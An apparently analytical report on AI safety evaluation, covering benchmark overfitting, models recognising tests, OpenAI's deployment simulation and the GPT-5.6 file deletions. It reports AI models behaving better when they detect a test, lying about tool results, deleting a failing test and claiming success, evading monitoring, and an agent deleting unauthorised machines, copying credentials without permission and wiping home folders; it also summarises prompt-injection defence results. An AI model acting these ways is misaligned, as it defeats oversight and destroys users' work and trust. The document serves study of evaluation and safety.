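The easiest way for an outsider to test for overfitting is to reword the benchmark's tasks. If an agent refuses a task in its published wording but carries out a paraphrase with the same meaning, its score depends partly on the wording. Li, Fung and colleagues found that none of the 40 suites in their survey systematically tests this. They recommend using at least five paraphrases of each test case and reporting confidence intervals and the rate of over-refusal.

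It is hard to reword a task without changing it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a study of chat models, handles this sensibly. It machine-translated each request into a distant language, such as Japanese, and back again, then flagged versions that were nearly identical to the original or so different that the meaning might have drifted. A model then separately checked whether the intent had survived. Every tested model received the same rewordings.

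Sensitivity to wording isn't necessarily overfitting. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) examines groups of paraphrases to find where a small change in wording makes a chat model refuse a request it had accepted. A model may be this sensitive without having been trained on any test suite. Evaluators should therefore also run the paraphrases on the model from before the new training. If rewording raises the unsafe-action rate by 5 points for both versions, the new training did not make the model more sensitive to wording.

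The nearest experiment on agent safety tests whether models recognise unsafe behaviour, not how they act. In *Enhancing Agent Safety Judgment*, Zhang and Zhu (2026) took 100 transcripts of unsafe agents and had language models rewrite each one in three ways. One version hid the harm behind technical language, so that stealing passwords became a "credential backup". Another added a plausible but incomplete justification, and the last added urgency or an appeal to authority. Zhang and Zhu mixed each set of unsafe transcripts with the same 100 safe ones and asked models to tell safe from unsafe. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with missed harms and false alarms.

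All six models in the main comparison scored lower when technical language hid the harm. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell from 77.5 to 63.5 and GPT-4o from 49.1 to 31.5. But when the rewrites added urgency or authority, Claude rose to 86.0 and DeepSeek-V3 from 45.8 to 63.8. A model that had only memorised the original wording should have done worse on all three kinds of rewrite. The rewrites were also meant to be harder, and the panel of models that approved them judged how challenging they were. The drop with technical language therefore mostly shows that disguised harm is harder to spot.

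GPT-4o did even worse. On the set with urgency and authority, it flagged 47.5% of the unsafe transcripts and 50.0% of the safe ones, which is no better than guessing.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* has a better design, because it compares each defended model with the same model before defence training and changes one feature at a time. In one experiment, the researchers put two harmless exam questions in a single prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, refused 6% of the questions placed first and 90% of those placed second. The original Llama refused 0.5% and 4%. To test for trigger words, the researchers proposed adding a word such as "sudo" to a harmless prompt and, as a control, a random technical term of similar length. One trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the control terms did not.

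These experiments measured needless refusals, so they don't tell us how many reworded attacks would get through against an agent.

### New tasks and unfamiliar attacks

Testing a model on new tasks can reveal more overfitting than rewording existing ones, because a model that has learned the structure of a suite's scenarios may still pass paraphrased versions. Most published comparisons for agents concern prompt injection, and their results are mixed.

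*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combines 60 new tasks in shopping, software management and daily life with attacks to make 560 test cases. Attacks on MetaSecAlign, Meta's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B, succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo and 9.0% on the new tasks.

The attack success rate is nearly five times as high, but the two sets of tasks differ in difficulty. The new tasks take about seven steps on average, compared with three and a half in AgentDojo, and the agent has more tools to choose from. Each new task also requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. An agent can do well on AgentDojo by ignoring every instruction in the text it reads, but on the new tasks it has to tell good instructions from bad ones, which would be harder for any model. Estimating overfitting would require comparing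 the gain over the original Llama on both suites.

The size of the increase also depends on who measures it. *SecPO* (2026) reports 2.2% on AgentDojo and 4.8% on AgentDyn for the same defended model, an increase of 2.6 points rather than 7.1.

*SecPO* also provides evidence that safety training can carry over to tests unlike the training data. It trained a Qwen model to resist injections using only ordinary instruction-following examples, with no agent transcripts, and none of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo or AgentDyn succeeded against the model. A near-zero attack success rate on AgentDojo therefore doesn't by itself show that a model was trained on AgentDojo.

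Even training on the suite itself may carry over to new attacks to some extent. *CoDeL* (2026) trained a defence on AgentDojo and then ran it unchanged against two sets of unfamiliar attacks, which succeeded 8.1% and 12.4% of the time. The first set succeeded 18.9% of the time against MetaSecAlign. However, only the attacks were new, because both sets reuse AgentDojo's tasks. The attacks also adapt to the defence, which makes them stronger than the suite's fixed attacks, so these rates can't be used directly in the formula for excess gain.

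### Training close to the test

The remaining tests change the training and keep the evaluation the same. The best published example is Anthropic's work on its tests for blackmail and sabotage, in which Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of data.

| Additional training data | Amount | Misalignment on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with harmless responses | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
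| Similar scenarios, with responses that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More of the scenarios with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two datasets did equally well on the test, but the advice did better on Anthropic's broader automated audit.

Training on the 85-million-token dataset produced worse audit results than training on the advice, probably in part because that dataset was similar to the test. A lack of reasons can't be the whole explanation, because the dataset also contained ethical reasoning. A common summary of this work, that teaching reasons carries over better than training close to the test, is roughly right but combines these two differences between the datasets.

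The quality of the reasoning clearly affected the test results. Claude produced the advice by rewriting each draft answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character and values it wants Claude to have. Without this step, misalignment on the test was 19% instead of about 1%, even though the advice was equally far from the test scenarios.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that Anthropic trained on scenarios like those in the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. We would expect this if part of its improvement was specific to the test. But the models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap this training caused.

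These experiments come close to the strongest test in the table, because they cover three amounts of suite-like data: none, about 30 million tokens and about 85 million tokens. But an excess gain can't be calculated from them, because Anthropic charts the audit results without giving the figures, and the audit covers many kinds of misbehaviour rather than new scenarios of the same kind and difficulty. The researchers also compared many datasets on the same test, so the lowest rates may be slightly too low because of selection. In most of the experiments they fine-tuned existing models, whereas a full production run involves much more training.

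### What a decisive experiment would look like

There seems to be no published study that applies the strongest test to a current frontier agent with matched new tasks. A developer could do it by training several copies of an agent that differ only in the amount of suite-like data, then running each copy on the suite and on the new tasks. With invented figures, clear overfitting would look like this:

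| Suite-like training data | Gain on the suite | Gain on new tasks | Excess gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 points | 5 points | 0 |
| Some | 10 points | 5 points | 5 points |
| Ten times as much | 15 points | 5 points | 10 points |

This pattern would be hard to explain except by overfitting. Harder tasks or a worse judge could shrink the gain on the new tasks, but they would not usually keep it flat while the gain on the suite tripled. If both gains grew together, the agent would be learning something general from the suite-like data, and the developer would have good reason to use more of it. OpenAI could run the same experiment on its training with conflicting edits.

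Outsiders can't test a commercial model for overfitting directly, because they have neither its training data nor its intermediate versions. They can reword benchmark tasks and write new ones, provided they test any older model before its developer withdraws it. With open-weight models, they can go further by comparing a defended model with the undefended original or by training small models themselves.

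For everything else, they depend on the developer to disclose which suites or similar scenarios it used in training, which scores it used to choose the final version, and how the model performed before safety training. A developer can publish all three without releasing any training data.

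## Checking whether the model behaves differently when tested

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can look the same as overfitting because both can produce high test scores and poor behaviour in deployment. But an overfitted model has not learned to behave safely outside familiar tasks, whereas a test-aware model has learned to but does so selectively. Broader training may help an overfitted model, but training a test-aware model on more tests might only make it better at recognising them.

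### Telling awareness from overfitting

Testers can separate the two by varying how familiar a task is and how much it looks like a test. The table gives invented unsafe-action rates for cases where only one of the two is present.

| Task | Overfitted model | Test-aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Suite task as published | 5% | 5% |
| Suite task made to look like real work | 5% | 15% |
| New task that looks like a test | 15% | 5% |
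| New task that looks like real work | 15% | 15% |

This complicates the comparison of suite tasks with newly written ones. A test-aware model also passes new tasks that look like tests, so its excess gain is zero. If the new tasks look like real work, the same model fails them, and the positive excess gain can be mistaken for overfitting. Testers therefore need to check how closely their new tasks resemble tests.

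Disguising a benchmark task usually also changes its wording, which could cause an overfitted model to fail. A cleaner test keeps the task the same and changes only what the model is told about its situation, or how it appears to represent that situation.

Even a well-hidden test can still miss conditions the agent will meet in deployment. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* gives the example of an agent that designs a company's security in a convincing simulation, but whose real job involves a different setup from the one simulated.

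Awareness of testing can also be hard to distinguish from overfitting. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) reports that three families of models scored safer on safety benchmarks after fine-tuning on about 106 million tokens of synthetic documents describing seven typical traits of evaluations. If ordinary training data contains enough writing about how people test AI, a model could start scoring safer in the same way without its developer intending it. Whether to call that overfitting depends on whether such documents count as "material close to the suite".

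### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest method is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* reports on a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues, in which the best models scored 0.71 to 0.77 on chat transcripts, compared with 0.81 for humans. On agent transcripts, models came much closer to human experts, who scored an almost perfect 0.996. Agent tests therefore seem particularly easy to recognise.

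Newer models are even better at telling tests from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had separate copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of the model's own work. The copies labelled 98.9–100% of transcripts from each group of benchmarks as tests, compared with 5.38% of real ChatGPT conversations. The clues were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called `solution.py`.

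These figures show that a model can recognise the tests when asked to look for them, but not that it realised during its work that it was being tested, or that realising this changed its behaviour.

Many models write out a chain of thought before they act, and a second model can search it for remarks about being in a test. Williams and colleagues found explicit remarks of this kind in 1.2–26.8% of runs on alignment tests, but in only 0.018% of real conversations. They also found "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about oversight, in 62–76% of the alignment-test runs and 0.12% of real conversations. In an example OpenAI published, a model told not to write code considers whether anyone could find out that it had.

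A model may recognise a test without saying so. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness* distinguishes three ways recognition can affect behaviour: the model states that it is in a test, its reasoning reflects the fact without stating it, or its behaviour changes with no trace in its reasoning. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos has shown the third. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026), researchers discarded every run in which the agent's private reasoning mentioned a test, but they acknowledge that this precaution isn't foolproof.

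**Interpreting its internal activity.** A probe looks for awareness in the numbers a model computes as it reads. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built one from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. With a(x) for the model's activations at the end of prompt x, the probe is the average difference

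v = (1/16) Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)],

and the score of any new prompt is a(x)·v / ‖v‖. A low score means that the prompt looks like a test to the model.

In all six open-weight models, the probe separated real chats from benchmark questions better than chance. But the correlation between its scores and what the models wrote was weak. It never exceeded 0.19, and in four models it was no stronger than for a random direction. A judge found no stated awareness of being tested in at least 93.9% of each model's answers.

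The probe may be detecting the format of benchmark questions rather than models' unspoken knowledge of being tested, since real chats and benchmark questions differ in format as well as purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* partly controlled for format and found that such probes mostly respond to the standard layout of benchmarks and fail on free-form prompts. Heidari and colleagues have some evidence that their probe detects more than layout, since pushing the activations towards its "test" side made models mention tests more often.

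Anthropic combines internal readings with behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript of an automated audit and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives hardly any estimate of how the awareness changed the choices, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because readers need that estimate to correct a safety score.

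### What happens when the belief changes

Models' awareness of being tested has grown quickly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), by a researcher at the testing organisation Apollo Research, puts it at 1–2% in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6% in later experimental models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that awareness in Chinese models rose from near zero to almost the level of American ones within a few months. But awareness affects a safety score only if the model acts on it, and the best way to find out is to change the model's belief about whether it is being tested and see whether the number of unsafe actions changes.

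Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, and injecting that awareness reduced it. If so, a safety score from a test that the model recognised would make the model look safer than it is.

A small experiment from November 2026 shows the same effect in a current agent. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), the experimenter used a honeypot, a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Adding one sentence, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, had these effects on how often Anthropic's models took the shortcut:

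| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The task was otherwise the same, so Fable 5.2 could evidently avoid the shortcut, and it did so more often when told about the test. We would expect this from a test-aware model, and it is hard to explain by overfitting. Fable 5.2 also cheated much less than any other model on the experimenter's wider benchmark, at about 10% on average compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. Yet it seemed to lie, overclaim and exploit weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. The experimenter calls all of this very tentative, and the table covers only one environment.

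The small change for Fable 5.1 is harder to interpret. Perhaps the model doesn't adjust its behaviour to tests, or perhaps it had already recognised the honeypot and the sentence added no new information. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by also removing cues that the scenario is a test, as Apollo did.

In a larger comparison by OpenAI researchers, however, all six models did worse in tests than on comparable decisions in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared success rates on long agent tasks in which the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. If this result holds generally, agent safety tests of this kind make models look more dangerous than they are, and awareness of being tested can't explain why models with good scores have bad incidents.

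Hsu and Arnesen think the gap may come from the purpose that models inferred for the test. The gap was largest for models whose outputs most often gave a wrong objective. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated produced no significant change. Telling it the correct objective substantially raised its success rate, and telling it an incorrect one lowered it. For example, a model that treats a task as a test of persistence may ignore a warning that it would follow in deployment.

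This may also help explain the result for Fable 5.2. The added sentence described the benchmark as measuring agent *behaviour*, so it hinted at the objective as well as announcing a test. In a chat setting, *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, which complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of ability rather than safety.

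Recognising a test can even make a model less careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* notes that models may comply more readily with harmful requests if there appear to be no real-world consequences. Prompts in these experiments therefore need careful wording. *The Shadow Self* (2026) compares a system prompt stating that agents are in production with real consequences against one stating that they are in a safety test with none. A difference in behaviour could come from the mention of a test or from the stated lack of consequences.

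Many models seem to change their behaviour only slightly when they detect a test. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a compliance gap above 1%, and another in which stated awareness of being tested had limited effect on behaviour. So a high rate of test awareness isn't enough to dismiss a score. A developer who wants to show that a score holds in deployment should publish the unsafe-action rate with and without the test cues.

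A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort capability scores. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for hard-to-find facts, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

### How deployment simulation works

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys several remedies, including making tests resemble real use. Deployment simulation goes further by reusing real conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) and the accompanying paper by Williams and colleagues describe this six-step method.

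1. **Sample past traffic.** OpenAI picks user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to that message and discards the rest.
2. **Remove identifying details.** Software removes account links and personal information. For the ChatGPT studies, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models.
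3. **Replace the old model's turn.** The new model writes the next response in place of the old one.
4. **Simulate tools where needed.** If the new model calls a tool, another language model supplies a plausible result, so that nothing happens on a live system.
5. **Label the result.** A grading model with fixed instructions marks each response for each kind of misbehaviour. A separate automated audit looks for kinds that nobody has listed yet.
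6. **Extrapolate a rate.** If K of N responses show the misbehaviour, the forecast is roughly K/N. OpenAI uses (K + ½)/(N + 1), so that a behaviour with no cases in the sample doesn't get a forecast of zero.

After release, the same grader can label real conversations with the new model, which shows how good the forecast was.

The simulated conversations are also hard to tell from real ones. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of them as tests, close to the 5.4% for real traffic, while it labelled almost all benchmark tasks as tests. So if a model does well on a suite and badly in simulation, it may have behaved better on the suite because it recognized the test. It may also have overfitted to the suite, since the simulated tasks are new as well as realistic. To distinguish between these explanations, testers would still need new tasks that look like tests.

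### How accurate the forecasts are

OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. It measures error as a factor. If r₁ is the forecast and r₂ the rate later observed, the error is

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

The median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times as big. The table shows the two GPT-5.4 forecasts that improved most on assuming the same rates as GPT-5.2, and the two that did worst compared with that assumption. All figures are per 100,000 turns.

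| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what tools returned | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Presenting facts it had itself marked as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. It also predicted that "calculator hacking", the last behaviour in the table, would become less common, but it became three times as common. That forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

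The simulation predicted the direction of change better than OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts. Among kinds of disallowed content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases. The difficult prompts were right in 7 of 13, hardly better than chance. Other test suites may have the same weakness, since overfitting isn't needed to explain this result.

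The result was much less impressive when the simulation was compared with the assumption that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, and its average score under the test OpenAI had chosen in advance was no better. OpenAI emphasises the categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where the simulation came closer in 8 of 11. But a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories selected because they changed, and a developer can't identify those categories before release.

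OpenAI also calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts preregistered, but the final figures were only partly so. OpenAI filed forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release, then improved the method and filed new ones on 20 April, after release but before the team had looked at the outcomes. After seeing the outcomes, the team corrected two errors. Williams and colleagues disclose all of this.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a lower median error of 1.2, but for a different comparison. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, which tests how faithful the simulation is, not how well it forecasts a new model. OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much since the GPT-5.5 card.

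### Why coding agents are harder to simulate

The 1.5 figure comes entirely from ChatGPT traffic and excludes Codex. For agents, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with Codex. OpenAI later used internal traffic for its GPT-5.6 forecasts too.

An agent session can involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on the state of files and servers at the time. Running an unreleased model on those systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore used a model to imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results, and read-only access to network services. It then showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. That model chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time when the imitating model had none of these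 aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, about what guessing would give.

When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, the simulated rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. This is encouraging, but the model's behaviour was already known. Williams and colleagues do not compare a forecast for a new coding agent with what that agent later did.

Realistic tool results also don't guarantee realistic effects. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank screens its customer-service agents in simulation. Tools that would change anything return invented responses, so the effects on the bank's systems remain untested. This hardly matters for some failures. If an agent in the same situation as PocketOS's had sent a deletion request to a simulated Railway, the request alone would have shown that the agent was overreaching. Untested effects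 would matter for the script that followed Windows junctions, because its damage appeared only when it ran.

### Future use, rare failures and outside checks

The forecasts assume that people will use the new model much as they used the old one. In the GPT-5.4 study, this assumption was fairly accurate. With a perfect imitation of the production environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But the models in that study were successive chat models with similar abilities. When an agent gains a new tool or can work unsupervised for much longer, people will give it tasks that the old traffic doesn't contain.

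OpenAI's method also replaces only one turn, so the new model continues a conversation that the old model has shaped. Preliminary experiments with several turns did not improve the chat forecasts. This limit could matter more for agents, since a new agent might get into situations that the old one never reached.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The labels are also a weak point, because graders often rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and future models may reason less openly.

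Outsiders can't repeat the study because only OpenAI has the conversations, but they can run a rougher version on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 of them. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the simulation picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time. This test was again for chat, and the researchers say agents would need separate validation.

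Some agent data is public. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions from a public dataset and from the research organisation Transluce's own work. Severe cases of evading monitoring and of overselling success each occurred in around 2% of sessions. In one session, the agent failed to convert one of a set of tests, deleted it, and reported that it had converted the set. These rates apply to agents already in use, but outsiders could start from such sessions to simulate how a new model would behave.

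## A worked case: OpenAI's destructive-action test and the GPT-5.6 file deletions

OpenAI has published scores on one test of destructive actions for ten models, from GPT-5-Codex to the GPT-5.6 family. Within a week of GPT-5.6's release on 9 July 2026, users reported that its largest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, had deleted their files. Because the test is in-house, any overfitting would have to come from training on situations similar to those in the test, or from choosing between model versions by their scores, rather than from leaked public items. Apart from the users' reports, nearly all the evidence comes from OpenAI.

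### The training and the test that checks it

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes how simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can lead a coding agent to run commands that wipe files or overwrite a project's history. The training with a simulated user covers much less of this danger, since it only rewards the agent for not reverting conflicting edits.

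Suppose the agent is renaming a function and the simulated user rewrites a paragraph of comments in the same file. The agent then finds changes it didn't make. It can work around them, or it can restore the version it last read, which erases the user's paragraph and loses the reward.

OpenAI then built the test to find out whether this training had worked. It measures whether a model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. OpenAI later described the testers as injecting the changes "adversarially" into the task. So the training and the test have the same trigger, an unexpected edit in the middle of a task, and almost the same rule for success.

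That is a reasonable way to check that the training had an effect, but a good score shows little about other ways of losing data. It's also unclear whether OpenAI kept the test scenarios out of the training. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) states that the test data for cybersecurity training did not overlap with the training set, but its section on destructive actions has no such statement. The omission doesn't show that the test and training data overlapped, but readers can't assume the test was held out.

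### Seven models with rising scores, and a harder test

The table combines the results from OpenAI's cards up to April 2026. Higher is better in every column. The last two columns come from a second test with long sessions, which OpenAI reported only for the four newest models.

| Model | Destructive action avoidance | Long sessions: user work preserved | Long sessions: perfect reversion |
|---|---|---|---|
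| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | none | none |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | none | none |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | none | none |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was apparently the first model to receive the training, and it scored only 5 points higher than GPT-5.1-Codex. The largest increase, 12 points, came with GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that model had the same kind of training, but OpenAI had also added instructions to Codex's command-line program for the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing. If the test included those instructions, as the GPT-5.6 card suggests, some of the gain came from the harness rather than the model.

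In the long-session test, the agent works for a long time in a folder that also contains a simulated user's work, and then has to undo its own changes and nothing else. "Perfect reversion" presumably means that it did exactly that. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse here than its predecessor, although it had done much better on the original test. Putting both results into the formula for excess gain, with unsafe rates of 24% and 12% on the original test and 82% and 92% on the long one, gives

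(24 − 12) − (82 − 92) = 22 percentage points.

The two tests differ in kind and difficulty, so this is not strong evidence that the gain was narrow. The long test requires the agent to revert changes, whereas the original test penalises reverting. GPT-5.3-Codex also almost never completed the long task properly, so its results may reflect a lack of ability as much as disregard for the user. Still, both tests measure whether a coding agent preserves a user's work, and a large gain on one did not carry over to the other.

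The next model, GPT-5.4, reversed the pattern, losing 2 points on the original test and gaining 45 on preserving user work in long sessions. OpenAI had probably begun training agents on the long task too by then, since the GPT-5.5 card describes training them to revert their own changes while protecting simulated user work. The long-session test is therefore not a clean held-out check for the later models either.

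GPT-5.5 has the best score in the series, 0.90, but it still lost user work in 43% of the long sessions. The score alone therefore gives a much too favorable picture of how it handles a cleanup in a shared folder. Most of its improvement over GPT-5.4 was in completing the reversion correctly, and user work survived only slightly more often.

### Whether GPT-5.6 scored worse

Two figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.83 and 0.44, are easy to misread next to the 0.90 for GPT-5.5. They come from two scoring rules in the same section of the GPT-5.6 card:

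| Model | Preserved the user's data | Preserved it and finished the task correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

The figure comparable to April's 0.90 is 0.83. The 0.44 was scored under a new rule that also requires the model to complete a challenging task correctly, so comparing it with the 0.90 would wrongly suggest a large drop. GPT-5.5 also scores 0.44 under the new rule.

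If both columns describe the same runs, each model completed the task without overwriting data in 44 out of 100 runs. GPT-5.5 failed without overwriting anything in another 44 and overwrote data in 12, while Sol failed without overwriting anything in 39 and overwrote data in 17. Users would generally prefer GPT-5.5's failures, because they can repeat a task but may not be able to recover overwritten data.

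The test conditions also changed. OpenAI says it tested and deployed earlier models with extra prompting to make them careful about overwriting. For GPT-5.6, it trained the models to avoid overwriting "without relying on extra cautious prompting" and also gave them more autonomy. OpenAI therefore seems to have tested Sol without the extra prompting it used for earlier models.

It isn't clear which conditions apply to GPT-5.5's new score of 0.88.

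| | With the extra prompting | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 (April) | 0.88, if OpenAI left it out in July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Not published | 0.83 |

If OpenAI retested GPT-5.5 without the extra prompting, the prompting made little difference to that model and the 5-point drop reflects the new model. If it retested GPT-5.5 with the prompting, the drop reflects both the new model and the changed instructions. OpenAI's comparisons also use recent versions of older models, whose scores can change for other reasons. For example, GPT-5.5's score against known prompt injections rose from 0.963 in the April card to 1.000 in the July card.

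OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks. If the tasks were independent, each model would need about 380 of them for a drop from 0.88 to 0.83 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The safest reading is therefore that Sol was no better than GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites and probably somewhat worse. The section also has no GPT-5.6 results for long sessions, the test closest to a risky cleanup.

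### What simulation showed before release

OpenAI also had evidence from its deployment simulation, in which a new model continues OpenAI employees' past coding sessions. OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all the misbehaviour was minor. GPT-5.5 acted as though pre-existing work was its own significantly more often, which is very close to what the training was supposed to prevent. This behaviour increased while the score on the destructive-action test rose from 0.86 to 0.90.

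The warning was clearer for GPT-5.6. The monitor that reads the simulated sessions grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Severity 3 is behaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. Severity 4 is behaviour that forms part of a broader misaligned plan, which OpenAI has not seen from Sol.

OpenAI found that Sol took severity-3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and it saw increases of a similar size when it monitored its own staff's use. Vaughan cites figures showing that destructive behaviour rose about sixfold, to 0.019%. OpenAI stresses that absolute rates remained low. It suspects the increase is partly due to Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, which its staff use heavily, and it noticed stronger effects when the system prompt included instructions to keep going.

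In one example from internal use, a user had authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find them where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead. It killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It stopped when the user objected, and later acknowledged that unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. In another example, a job couldn't read its files in the cloud, so Sol searched hidden caches for login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission. That resembles what the PocketOS agent did with its stray API token in April.

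OpenAI describes the general pattern as overeagerness combined with a permissive reading of instructions, in which the model assumes it may do anything the user hasn't clearly forbidden. It advised users to supervise the agent, particularly in long sessions. The finding also appears in the card's introduction, but in a point that begins with cybersecurity, so a developer deciding on permissions could easily miss it.

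The low rates were compatible with a few public disasters soon after launch. The monitor may have missed some destructive actions, since an earlier version caught 97.6% of 21 real severity-3 transcripts in OpenAI's test but only 69% of borderline cases. More importantly, 0.019% is about one in 5,300. If each of the 8 million weekly users Dong reported in July had one turn like those in the simulation, there would be around 1,500 destructive actions a week, compared with 240 at GPT-5.5's rate. Ordinary users may have a lower rate than OpenAI's staff, whose work and settings differ, and OpenAI warns against treating these results as a direct measure of outside use.

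### The deletions in July

The best-known case is that of Matt Shumer, an AI investor and founder. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, he was running Sol in Codex's high-autonomy Ultra mode. During a cleanup task, a sub-agent (a helper that the main agent starts) assigned to review the work ran a command to delete his whole home folder. It had deleted most of his files before he stopped it.

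Bruno Lemos, a developer, lost a production database. *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac* (鹭羽, 2026) reports that he had asked for a small set of basic data to test his app locally. The model supplied it, ran end-to-end tests, and then began cleaning up data without being asked. Lemos had made a manual backup an hour earlier, so he presumably lost little. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* reports that he was also using full-access mode, which lets the agent work without the usual restrictions.

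The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) dates the event to 12 July, three days after the model's release. On 16 July, Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published OpenAI's findings on "a handful of reports" (reproduced in Willison, 2026). The deletions most commonly happened when the user had enabled full access and was running Codex without its sandbox or auto-review, a feature that checks risky actions and rejects them. The model would try to change the `$HOME` variable to define a temporary folder, then mistakenly delete the real home folder.

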